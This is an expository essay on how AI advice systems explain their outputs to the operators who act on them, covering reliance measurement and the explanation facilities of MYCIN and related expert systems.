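# Explaining AI system outputs to the people who act on them

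## What operators need an explanation for

Many computer systems give advice to a person who decides what to do with it. A program recommends a drug dose, and a doctor prescribes it or something else. Software scores a loan applicant, and a loan officer decides what to offer. An explanation here is information, given with the output, about how the system arrived at it or why it is reasonable. Researchers have built systems that can explain their output since the 1970s, and by the early 1980s they were arguing about what those explanations should provide.

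An operator is the person who receives a system's output and decides what to do with it. An operator can accept the output, reject it, change it, or ask for more information before deciding. The option to change it is easy to overlook because many experiments only let participants accept or reject. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some picked a treatment one step away from the plan the system had mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor.

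The first systems to offer explanations were expert systems, which give advice by applying rules or procedures obtained from human experts. Several early ones were medical, including MYCIN, which advised on antimicrobial therapy, and the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which advised on doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. People wrote every rule in these programs, so in principle other people can read them. But most of the rules are rules of thumb. Swartout (1981) pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that such rules may work in most cases and still give wrong results in unusual ones, and that a program can often handle only a narrow range of problems. He wanted explanations partly so that users could notice when they had pushed a system beyond its competence.

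Nobody writes the rules that a learned model follows. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and those parameters then determine what it does with a new case. Classifiers that read X-rays and the language models behind chatbots are both built this way. An engineer can print out every parameter and still have nothing a doctor could use. Such models are often called "black boxes", and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) attributes the label to the difficulty of extracting the logic behind an output in a form that people understand.

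### Operators and everyone else

Other people want explanations too, for other purposes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles around a machine learning system: people who create it, people who give it inputs and read its outputs ("operators"), people who make decisions with its help ("executors"), people affected by those decisions, people whose data trained it, and people who examine it. In a military operation, the operator may be an analyst and the executor a commander, while in a bail hearing the judge may well be both. Because the explanation matters for the decision, "operator" covers both roles from here on.

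A developer wants to improve the system, so an explanation is useful to her if it exposes a fault she can fix, perhaps one that shows up only across thousands of cases. Tomsett and colleagues note that an auditor reviewing past decisions needs the explanation as it stood when each decision was made, so the system must either store its explanations or regenerate them identically later. That may take a lot of resources for a model that keeps updating. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score next time, or on what grounds to contest the decision. This can conflict with the interests of the lender, who may fear that applicants who understand the scoring will game it.

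An operator has to make a decision about one particular case, and may know things about it that the system was never given. An explanation of how the model behaves on average may be useful to its developer, but the operator cannot determine from it whether this particular output is wrong.

Suresh and colleagues reasonably object to sorting people by role at all. Doctors and patients both count as "end users" of a diagnostic tool, but their medical knowledge is very different, and a person's needs change as they get used to the system. It is therefore safer to define "operator" by the decision someone faces than by a fixed set of needs. According to the same paper, the distinction gets lost in practice because designers of explanation methods often do not identify an intended user, and many of the methods end up most understandable to people who build models.

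### What physicians asked for

The best-known early evidence on what operators want comes from *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), which used a questionnaire to ask 146 physicians about computer systems that give clinical advice. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for such a system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with a mean of 1.42. Ratings for this item also had the smallest spread, so the respondents largely agreed on it. Portability came second at 1.14, and simulating physicians' own thought processes got 0.64. Never making an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) were near the bottom.

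The ranking suggests that these physicians expected wrong advice and wanted the means to deal with it. The last figure doesn't show that they were indifferent to accuracy, because the item said "never", and a doctor who has worked with fallible colleagues may reasonably not insist on perfection.

The sample calls for some caution. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had registered for a Stanford University course on medical computing taught by researchers who were building such systems. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors, 41% of the 149 approached. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, although in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Groups of physicians differed elsewhere in the questionnaire but not in these demands, which supports the result.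 Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards; they had become more demanding overall (the mean rose from 0.44 to 0.72) but ranked the demands in much the same order. Still, 46% of the whole sample had no experience with computers. The survey recorded what physicians thought they would want and did not test whether having it would improve their decisions.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and ask their questions aloud as they went. He answered the questions himself, taped the sessions and had them transcribed. The participants asked three kinds of question.

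Some concerned method. "How do you calculate your body store goal?" asked one user, meaning the amount of the drug that the program aimed to have in the patient's body, and added that the figure was lower than expected. Others asked for a justification: "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout's answer was that the patient had surgery coming up, and surgery can make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. The last kind concerned the meaning of words. The program had asked whether renal function was stable, and the user had a patient whose kidneys worked abnormally but were not changing. Did that count as stable? (It did.)

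These questions affect the operator's choices in different ways. The user asked about the goal because the program gave a different figure from the one they expected. A list of the steps in the calculation would let them find where the difference arose. The answer about surgery gives the operator a fact about the patient to check. If the operation has been cancelled, the reason for the lower dose no longer applies, and the operator can see that without knowing anything about the program. A misunderstanding over "stable" causes problems earlier, because a wrong input can make the output wrong however good the program is.

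The program's existing explanation routines could list the steps it had performed, which answered the question about method but not the one about the temporary reduction. The programmers knew the medical reason for the reduction when they wrote that step, but they left it out because the program could run without it. A replay explains an output by reporting the system's own steps, while a justification uses facts about the field to explain why an output or a rule is reasonable. Operators in the trials asked for both, but Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts or give counts, so it is unclear how often they asked for each.

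### Right outputs, wrong outputs

After all these questions, the operator still has to decide whether to accept the system's output, and can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting an output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers distinguish these three behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that neither trust nor reliance guarantees the other. For example, a person short of time may follow a system she does not trust.

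A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *a* the rate at which the operator accepts right outputs, and *b* the rate at which the operator accepts wrong ones. Let *r* be the chance that the operator, having rejected a wrong output, finds the right answer. Then the accuracy of operator and system together is

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)·*r*

The first term covers right outputs that the operator accepts, and the second covers wrong outputs that the operator rejects and replaces with the right answer. Changing an output counts as rejecting it. A rejected right output adds nothing, which fits tasks with a single right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues analyze the special case of yes-or-no decisions, where *r* is 1 because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

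Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the operator repairs 70% of the errors he rejects.

| Operator's behaviour | *a* | *b* | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts nine outputs in ten, right or wrong alike | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.734 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accepts nearly all right outputs and half the wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first operator does worse than the system would alone. He overrules one output in ten, but he overrules right and wrong outputs at the same rate. Since there are four times as many right outputs, he spoils more than he fixes. Only the third operator improves on what the system would do alone.

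If an explanation makes the first operator more willing to accept whatever the system outputs, his accuracy rises from 0.734 towards a maximum of 0.80. As long as *a* and *b* are equal, accuracy rises linearly with the acceptance rate, up to *p*. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no decisions. An explanation that only makes the operator accept more outputs therefore cannot make the pair more accurate than the system alone, because that would require it to make *a* and *b* differ.

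The operator and system together do better than the system alone when the share of outputs the operator corrects, (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*r*, exceeds the share that were right but the operator rejects, *p*(1 − *a*). With the numbers above, the operator must reject wrong outputs at least 5.7 times as readily as right ones. If the system is right 95% of the time and *r* stays the same, the factor rises to 27, so an operator has to be much more discerning to improve on a more accurate system.

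However, encouragement alone may help an operator who is too suspicious but can already tell right outputs from wrong ones to some degree. With *a* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.50, the pair scores 0.79, and raising both by 0.05 increases the score to 0.823. Encouragement helps in this example only because the operator can already partly distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helped people judge the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, explanations raised appropriate reliance by a few percentage points, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Teach and Shortliffe had recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". By the same reasoning, persuasiveness is a risk unless the explanation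 is less persuasive when the advice is wrong.

### Measuring reliance

To estimate *a* and *b*, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong, and usually arranges for some to be wrong. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) recruited 121 people online and showed each of them 12 loan applications, each with a recommendation. Four of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people followed.

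The overall acceptance rate would have been much less informative. Jakubik and colleagues calculate that if a system is right two times in three, and people follow it two times in three, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which outputs they follow. The range narrows to the system's own accuracy as acceptance approaches 100%.

But a participant who approves a loan that the system also favours may have relied on the system or reached the same view alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision matches the advice. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice and another one after it. Two measures are common in this design. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.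 Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. These are roughly *a* and 1 − *b* for cases of disagreement.

When an experiment gives advice to one group and none to another, participants have no first answer to compare with their advised one, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the rates indirectly. For each item, it treats the share of the unadvised group who disagreed with the system as the room for change, and compares this with how far the advised group's decisions moved.

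Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with asking people for an answer before showing them the system's advice. In many workplaces nobody records such an independent judgement, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may cling to it. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 still used this two-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay participants, often crowd workers, so few of these measurements come from people who make such decisions for a living.

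Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The first operator in the table above is an example. He would have scored 0.94 if he had sorted the outputs perfectly. Of the 0.206 he lost, 0.08 came from rejecting right outputs and 0.126 from accepting wrong ones that he could have repaired. His main fault by the usual definition is therefore over-reliance, yet he would score higher if he accepted every output.

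Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two losses. They define reliance as the probability of following the system when it and the person disagree, and they ask what an ideal decision-maker would score with the same level of reliance. Any loss the ideal decision-maker still has at that level comes from relying too much or too little. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the system on the wrong occasions. If we apply this loosely to the example, an operator who also accepted 90 outputs in 100 but chose them perfectly would score 0.87. So 0.07 of the shortfall comes from accepting too many outputs, and 0.136 from failing to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

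They also remark in a footnote that an explanation would make no difference to their ideal decision-maker. An explanation of a recommendation derives from the case and the recommendation, so someone who has both and reasons perfectly about them learns nothing new from it. Real operators reason imperfectly and have limited time. If an explanation helps them, it must be because it shows them something they would have missed or replaces work they could not have done.

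## Replaying the rules a system used

To give a replay, a program has to record its steps as it works on a case and then pick out those that bear on the operator's question. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, calls the result a reasoning trace explanation and traces it back to MYCIN. MYCIN's developers published its rules and many of its answers, so we can follow a replay from the program's code to the text the doctor read.

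MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections, at first those of the blood. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes the problem it addressed. A specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the organism, and the doctor may have to choose a drug before then. MYCIN asked the doctor questions, inferred which organisms were likely, and recommended drugs against them.

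### Rules, goals and the record of a consultation

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Scott, Clancey and colleagues use Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (one of the two results of a common staining test) and a coccus (round), the rule concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that it is Neisseria, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.

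A certainty factor is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how strongly evidence supports a conclusion (positive values) or counts against it (negative values). The expert who supplied a rule also supplied its factor, which is a judgement of strength, not a probability. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains that the program multiplies the rule's factor by the lowest certainty among its conditions. For example, if a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the program treats it as false and the rule has no effect.

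The program chooses which rules to try by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needs. The top goal is to find a treatment. That requires knowing whether any organism needs treating, so the program looks up the rules that could settle this and examines their conditions. Each condition it cannot yet decide becomes a new goal, with its own list of rules. When the rules cannot settle a goal, the program prompts the doctor for the answer. For laboratory results, it prompts the doctor before trying the rules, since the doctor may already have the answer. The program normally tries every relevant rule because several weak pieces of evidence may add up, and it stops early only if one rule establishes the answer with certainty.

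Nearly every question therefore comes from a particular rule that the program is trying to apply. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, Shortliffe first used this for debugging. He added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the project's weekly meetings, the researchers saw that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. But the command could show only one rule, and the doctor could not find out why the program was trying that rule. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with a WHY command, added a HOW command, and gave both a record to search.

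That record is the history tree. Each node is a goal, such as identifying the first organism, and holds the question the program asked or the rules it tried. It also shows whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule's condition creates a new goal, the program places the new node below the goal the rule was meant to settle.

To turn rules into English, the programmers gave each building block of the rule language a short text with numbered gaps. For example, a function that looks things up in a table has the text "the (2) associated with (1) is known". The program makes this a readable condition by filling gap 2 with "list of likely pathogens" and gap 1 with "the portal of entry of the organism". Another kind of template describes what each position in a piece of code contains. The third position in a conclusion always holds the value, so a routine can find every rule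 that concludes "Neisseria" by checking that position. Scott and colleagues count 60 building blocks. An expert can add a rule made of these blocks without anyone having to write an explanation for it.

### WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues reproduce part of a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program first restates this as a question about why the hospital matters, since "why" could mean several things. It then prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal.

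The answer separates the conditions the program has already established from the one still open. The program has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The rule has a second conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for a different organism, which the program prints last because it is irrelevant to the current goal.

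The doctor types WHY again, and the program answers that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, using Rule 003. The doctor then asks about numbered conditions from the first answer, typing HOW 1.3 to find out how the program established that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen), and the program took the stronger conclusion. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, the program answers, "You said so [question 11]."

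The goals and rules in this dialogue fit together like this:

```
identity of the organism
   Rule 003 needs the category of the organism
      Rule 037 needs  gram stain         (doctor's answer to question 11)
                      shape
                      use of oxygen      (Rule 027)
                      hospital-acquired? (question 15)
```

WHY moves up the tree, from a question to the goal behind it, and each further WHY moves up another level. HOW moves down, from a conclusion to the rules that produced it and eventually to the doctor's answers. A doctor who follows HOW down to question 11 and realises that she entered the wrong stain can type CHANGE 11 and answer again. In the user trials of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, users who misunderstood questions risked entering wrong inputs. An operator can use HOW to find such an input afterwards.

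The answer to WHY shows Rule 037's own factor of 0.8 and lists the established conditions without their certainties, so she has to ask for those separately. If the program's certainty in one condition were only 0.6, the conclusion's certainty would be 0.48, and she couldn't tell that from the first answer.

### Why not something else?

A doctor who disagrees with MYCIN usually has another organism in mind. She can type a question, such as why the program ruled out streptococcus. The program identifies the type of question by matching it against about 50 patterns, then runs a routine written for that type to find the answer.

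For a "why not" question, the routine retrieves every rule that could have led to the missing conclusion and looks in the history tree for what stopped each one. In the example from Scott and colleagues, the only such rule is Rule 033. Its second clause requires a coccus, and the program had already established that the organism was not one, so it never tried the rule. The doctor then asks why the organism is not a coccus, and learns that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape. The disagreement now depends only on the organism's shape, which somebody can check under a microscope.

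This is probably the most useful form of replay for an operator who suspects an error. WHY and HOW take her through the program's own reasoning, but here she starts from the answer she expected and finds the condition that led the program to a different one. One of Swartout's users was in this position when the program set a lower dose goal than he expected.

Replaying the rules works less well when the program never tried the relevant one. In another published example, the doctor asks whether the program found out about a blood count. It did not, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count and the program never tried that rule. It would have needed Rule 109 only to decide whether the organism was a contaminant, and it never needed to decide that. The doctor asks why not and gets a list of six rules, including Rule 109. She picks one and finally reaches a clause that failed. Each answer is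 correct, but she has to know which rule number to pick.

### Leaving steps out

The MYCIN group expected trouble with long chains. Rule 140 concludes that an organism that is gram-positive and a rod belongs to the category "gram-positive rods". A doctor gains nothing from seeing that step. Davis (1980), in *Explanation*, therefore looked for a measure of how far apart two goals are, so that an answer could cover several small steps at once. He used

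distance of a step = −log(certainty factor of its rule)

A rule's distance is the negative logarithm of its factor, so a factor of 1 gives a distance of zero and lower factors give longer distances. Distances add across steps, so the total is the negative logarithm of the product of the factors. The program scales the distance from the current question to the top of the tree to 10, and the doctor can type a number after WHY to set how much of that distance one answer should cover.

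In Davis's example, the program asks whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms. Three rules connect this question to the choice of organisms to treat:

| Rule | What it helps determine | Factor | −log (natural) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 054 | whether the organism is causing significant disease | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 021 | where in the body the infection is | 1.0 | 0 |
| 095 | which organisms treatment should cover | 0.9 | 0.105 |

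The three steps make up about two-fifths of the distance to the top, so WHY 4 gives a single answer, that the program needs the number of organisms to determine which organisms the therapy should cover. A doctor who finds this too brief can type EXPLAIN to see the steps in between.

Davis acknowledges that the measure is rough. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the formula resembles information theory but lacks its justification, and he values it mainly as a way to make answers longer or shorter. He also points out that it ignores what the user knows. Two rules with the same factor have the same distance, even if the doctor knows one well and has never heard of the other.

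He treats rules with a factor of 1 as definitions. Rule 140 is one, but Rule 162, which also has a factor of 1, is medical advice to cover a particular group of bacteria when a patient with weakened defences has a blood infection that entered through the gut. A doctor might well want to see that advice or dispute it, yet the metric gives it no weight because the expert who wrote it was sure. Meanwhile, a rule with a factor of 0.2 adds about 15 times as much distance as one with a factor of 0.9. The formula measures how hesitant the expert was, which is only loosely related to how much the reader needs to be told. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) later built a prototype that used separate ratings of complexity and importance to fit explanations to the user.

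### Explanations that come from the running rules

The main argument for replay is that the explanation cannot easily diverge from what the program does. Davis put accuracy first among his design criteria, ahead of comprehensibility, and writes about the temptation to make MYCIN's less impressive behaviour look better than it was. His explanation routines read the same rule that the program is about to execute. If an expert lowers the factor in Rule 037 from 0.8 to 0.5, the program draws a weaker conclusion, and the next WHY prints 0.5 and "suggestive" instead of "strongly suggestive". If a programmer had written a separate paragraph to explain the rule, somebody would have to remember to update it.

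This agreement is strongest for the content of the rules. The explanation routines do not read the part of the program that decides which rules to try and when. Programmers built knowledge of that part into the routines by hand, and Davis concedes that almost any change to it requires a matching change to the explanations. To list rules that the program has yet to try, HOW relies on special software that simulates the program. Replay therefore guarantees that the operator sees the real rule, but the reliability of its account of why that rule came up depends on how well programmers maintain it.

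The English can also mislead, because every rule that contains a building block uses the wording of that block's template. Davis found that phrases such as "not known with certainty" often confused people, so he had the program print the numerical definition next to them (for this phrase, a certainty of at least 0.2 and below 1).

An explanation most needs to match a system's behaviour when that behaviour is wrong. Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1973 that experts must be able to identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that they can correct them. Davis demonstrates this with TEIRESIAS, a companion program through which experts could question MYCIN and add rules. In his example, MYCIN concludes that a patient's infection may come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert objects to the second. TEIRESIAS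 then shows the rule responsible. This rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*, and one of its conditions is that the category of the organism is not known.

The expert thinks the program should have determined the category, so he asks HOW about that condition. Two rules could have supplied the category, but both failed, one because it requires a hospital-acquired infection, which this patient does not have. No rule covers infections acquired outside a hospital. After three HOW questions, the expert has traced the wrong diagnosis to this gap, and he starts to write the missing rule.

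This is a demonstration, not a test, since Davis created the gap himself by deleting a rule, and the expert in the transcript logs in as Dr. Davis. It also shows how a developer would use replay, because a doctor with a patient to treat would not write Rule 383. But she could use the same answers to see that the case for *Pseudomonas* is weak and depends on the program failing to determine something she may be able to work out herself, which is a good reason to discount it.

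A replay doesn't show whether a rule is sound. The program prints bad rules the same way it prints good ones, and only a reader who knows the medicine will notice a bad one. Davis argues that doctors should find the rules natural because other doctors supplied them, but says that nobody had yet tried to prove this formally.

### What replay shows badly

Some replays are too long to use. In one example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks how MYCIN used the fact about an organism's need for oxygen. The answer lists 17 rules by number: three that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but failed for other reasons. To learn why the failed rules failed, the doctor has to type in their numbers.

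Other steps have nothing to do with medicine. When a doctor asks why the program did not use Rule 112, the answer is that it would have reasoned in a circle. To identify the organism, it needed to know about an earlier organism. For that it needed the oxygen requirement, and for that the category, which Rule 112 infers from the identity. This explanation accurately describes how the program avoided an endless loop, but it gives the doctor no information about the patient. Southwick notes that most expert systems contain many such rules, for internal bookkeeping or smoother questioning, and that they appear in the explanation alongside the medical ones. Swartout met the same problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor.

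Medical rules also contain bookkeeping. Experts and programmers put certain conditions first so that the program would rule out hopeless cases early or ask its questions in a better order. The printed rule doesn't show this, so a doctor may look for a medical reason for the order when there is none. Davis says that such omissions are often the cause when his explanations are cryptic.

A replay can describe an important step at the wrong level of detail. Rule 003 is central to the dialogue above, and its main condition is that the organism and the members of its category "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". The last two words are probably the internal names of two properties, the need for oxygen and the pattern of growth. The purpose is to keep the members of the family that resemble this organism, but the program does this with a table lookup, so the replay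 describes a table lookup.

A replay works only if the system's builders chose steps of the right size. In Davis's chess example, a program that explains a move by reporting that it "picked the best choice" reveals too little, and one that lists its operations on the computer's registers gives too much detail for the reader to follow the game. MYCIN's designers used one rule as the smallest step, which usually suited doctors because the experts had already divided their knowledge into pieces of that size. Davis doubts that every program has a suitable step size. He expects little from replaying the arithmetic of a program that analyses electrical circuits, or of one that diagnoses disease by calculating probabilities, because the reader would have to translate each number back into physics or medicine.

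MYCIN itself had a part that Davis's methods could not explain. The program expressed some of its drug selection in rules, but it used complicated LISP code for much of the search for the fewest drugs that covered all the likely organisms with the fewest side effects. A doctor could trace the diagnosis back to a single stain, but she could not find out in the same way why the program preferred one combination of drugs to another, even though she had to prescribe the drugs.

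Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether the user can act on a conclusion or refute it, and warns that some explanations only leave people feeling satisfied. By that standard, replay works best when the error lies in an input, a failed condition or a missing rule, since the operator can find these by following the tree. It works less well when the operator doubts the rule itself. Davis imagines a user who reads that a gram-negative rod caught in hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas* and asks why. The reason is that such bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN did not contain that fact.

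## What the rules leave out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, repeatedly found gaps like this one when he tried to teach medical students from the program's rules. It had seemed reasonable to expect that students could learn from the rules, since doctors had supplied them. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, the tutoring program he built to teach them. GUIDON presents a patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports. The student asks for more information and suggests a diagnosis, and GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same case.

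MYCIN's rules worked well for diagnosis. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) cites formal evaluations in which MYCIN showed a high level of expertise. But Clancey was surprised that MYCIN's explanations helped students very little.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that most, perhaps all, of the problems of tutoring recur when a system explains itself to inexperienced users. An operator doesn't have to solve later cases alone, as a student does, but in judging the output in front of her she has to notice when a generally sound rule doesn't suit her patient, and for that she needs much of what the student needs. Clancey based his argument on a close study of the rules and on sample dialogues, and he did not test whether better explanations led to better decisions.

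### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the missing steps, using the medicine of the time:

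```
tetracycline in a young child
   → the drug settles in growing bone (chelation)
      → the teeth discolour
         → an undesirable change in the body
            → do not give tetracycline
```

MYCIN contained only the first and last lines, so no WHY or HOW command could retrieve the three in between, which explain that the rule is there to prevent discoloured teeth. A doctor who knows this can deliberately break the rule when a child has an infection that may be fatal and there is no good alternative to tetracycline, since discoloured teeth are then the lesser harm. With only the rule, she cannot tell whether breaking it would risk the child's teeth or the child's life.

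Clancey's other example concerns *Coccidioides* meningitis, which people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. It once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because unusual winds had carried the organism there, so patients could catch it without visiting the valley. A rule based on travel to the valley would miss such patients, but a doctor who knows that travel matters only because it exposes people to the organism can ask whether they were exposed some other way.

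How much of a causal chain to show depends on what the reader already knows, and it is hard to judge. A reader can ask how tetracycline settles in bone, and a few more questions lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks most readers are satisfied once they learn that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know that doctors avoid drugs with unpleasant effects such as nausea or diarrhoea. Readers also don't need an explanation of why people don't want black teeth.

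GUIDON had a partial remedy: notes that experts attached to some rules. Rule 578 concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.5, that *Pseudomonas* may be causing bacterial meningitis in a badly burned patient. According to the attached note, the surface of a severe burn is sterile at first, different bacteria then settle on it, and by the fifth day gram-negative ones have invaded the tissue below. A doctor who reads this and whose patient was burned an hour ago can see that the rule probably does not apply yet. But the program only prints the note and does not reason with it, so the note can become outdated when someone changes the rule.

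### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds and illustrates them with Rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. The rule applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial. It then gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

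| Kind of knowledge | What it explains | For the steroids rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Why the conclusion follows from the evidence | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
| Structure | Which general categories the evidence and the conclusion belong to | Taking steroids is one way to be a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences; the three organisms are gram-negative rods, an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis |
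| Strategy | Why the program considers this evidence now | While working out the range of possible diagnoses, look for factors that widen it |

A sample MYCIN consultation shows how leaving out structure can mislead an operator. The program asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the doctor answers no. From this it concludes with complete certainty that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and then, with the same certainty, that the patient has not received steroids. The steroids rule fails, and the program never asks about steroids. If the doctor did not realise that steroids make a patient a compromised host, her answer has removed a relevant fact from the case. She can discover this afterwards only if she thinks to ask how the program knew about the steroids.

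Support also varies from rule to rule. Clancey distinguishes four kinds of justification:

- **Identification.** The rule recognises something by the properties of its class. A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides*, for example.
- **Cause.** The evidence and the conclusion are linked by a process, as in the steroids rule. Usually an earlier problem causes the disease, though some rules reason from a symptom back to its cause.
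- **World fact.** The rule uses common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant.
- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a definition in the field. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient did not receive it adequately, because "adequately" means that enough of the drug reached the body.

For all of these rules except causal ones, Clancey thinks it is enough to name the property, fact or definition. Causal rules need further explanation, which doctors often cannot give. Following Szolovits and Pauker, he distinguishes three cases. Doctors may understand the process well, know only the direction of cause and effect, or have observed a correlation that nobody can explain. MYCIN's rules look the same in all three cases, but a doctor with an unusual patient has more reason to be careful with an unexplained correlation.

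In causal rules, Clancey says, the certainty factor mixes the strength of the association with how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads 0.4 next to *E. coli* therefore can't tell whether the expert thought the organism was likely or only dangerous to overlook.

### Up to a familiar idea, then down to the case

People often expect a deeper explanation to go into finer detail, as when a chemist explains a reaction by the behaviour of atoms. Clancey found that doctors tended to explain their rules by moving to something more general. His main example is the leukopenia rule. If a blood count shows fewer than 2.5 thousand white cells, the rule suggests *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). He expands it like this:

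```
white cell count below 2.5
   → leukopenia (too few white cells)
      → immunosuppression
         → compromised host
         → infection by organisms normally found in the body
      → gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae
   → E. coli, Pseudomonas, Klebsiella
```

The explanation moves from the blood count to the general idea of a patient with weakened defences, and then to the particular organisms. The rule contained none of the steps in between. MYCIN had no term for leukopenia, and its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

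Clancey thinks this works because a reader first wants to know what part the evidence plays in the disease. She already has a rough picture of infection as a war between the body and invading organisms. Once she sees that a low white count means weak defences, the rule makes sense. She can ask later how white cells kill bacteria, though most people never do. The same explanation covers the steroids rule, so she learns one idea instead of two unrelated lists of organisms.

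The rule about protein in the spinal fluid shows how much a general idea can simplify. It divides the protein level into five ranges and gives each range certainties for or against some or all of four kinds of meningitis (bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous). The expert summarised it by saying that he thinks of viral infection below 40 and of the other three above 100. Asked to explain further, he said that a low value suggests a short-term process and a high one a severe or long-term process, and finally that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. A reader who knows the first summary could notice a certainty typed with the wrong sign, which would be hard to spot from the rule alone.

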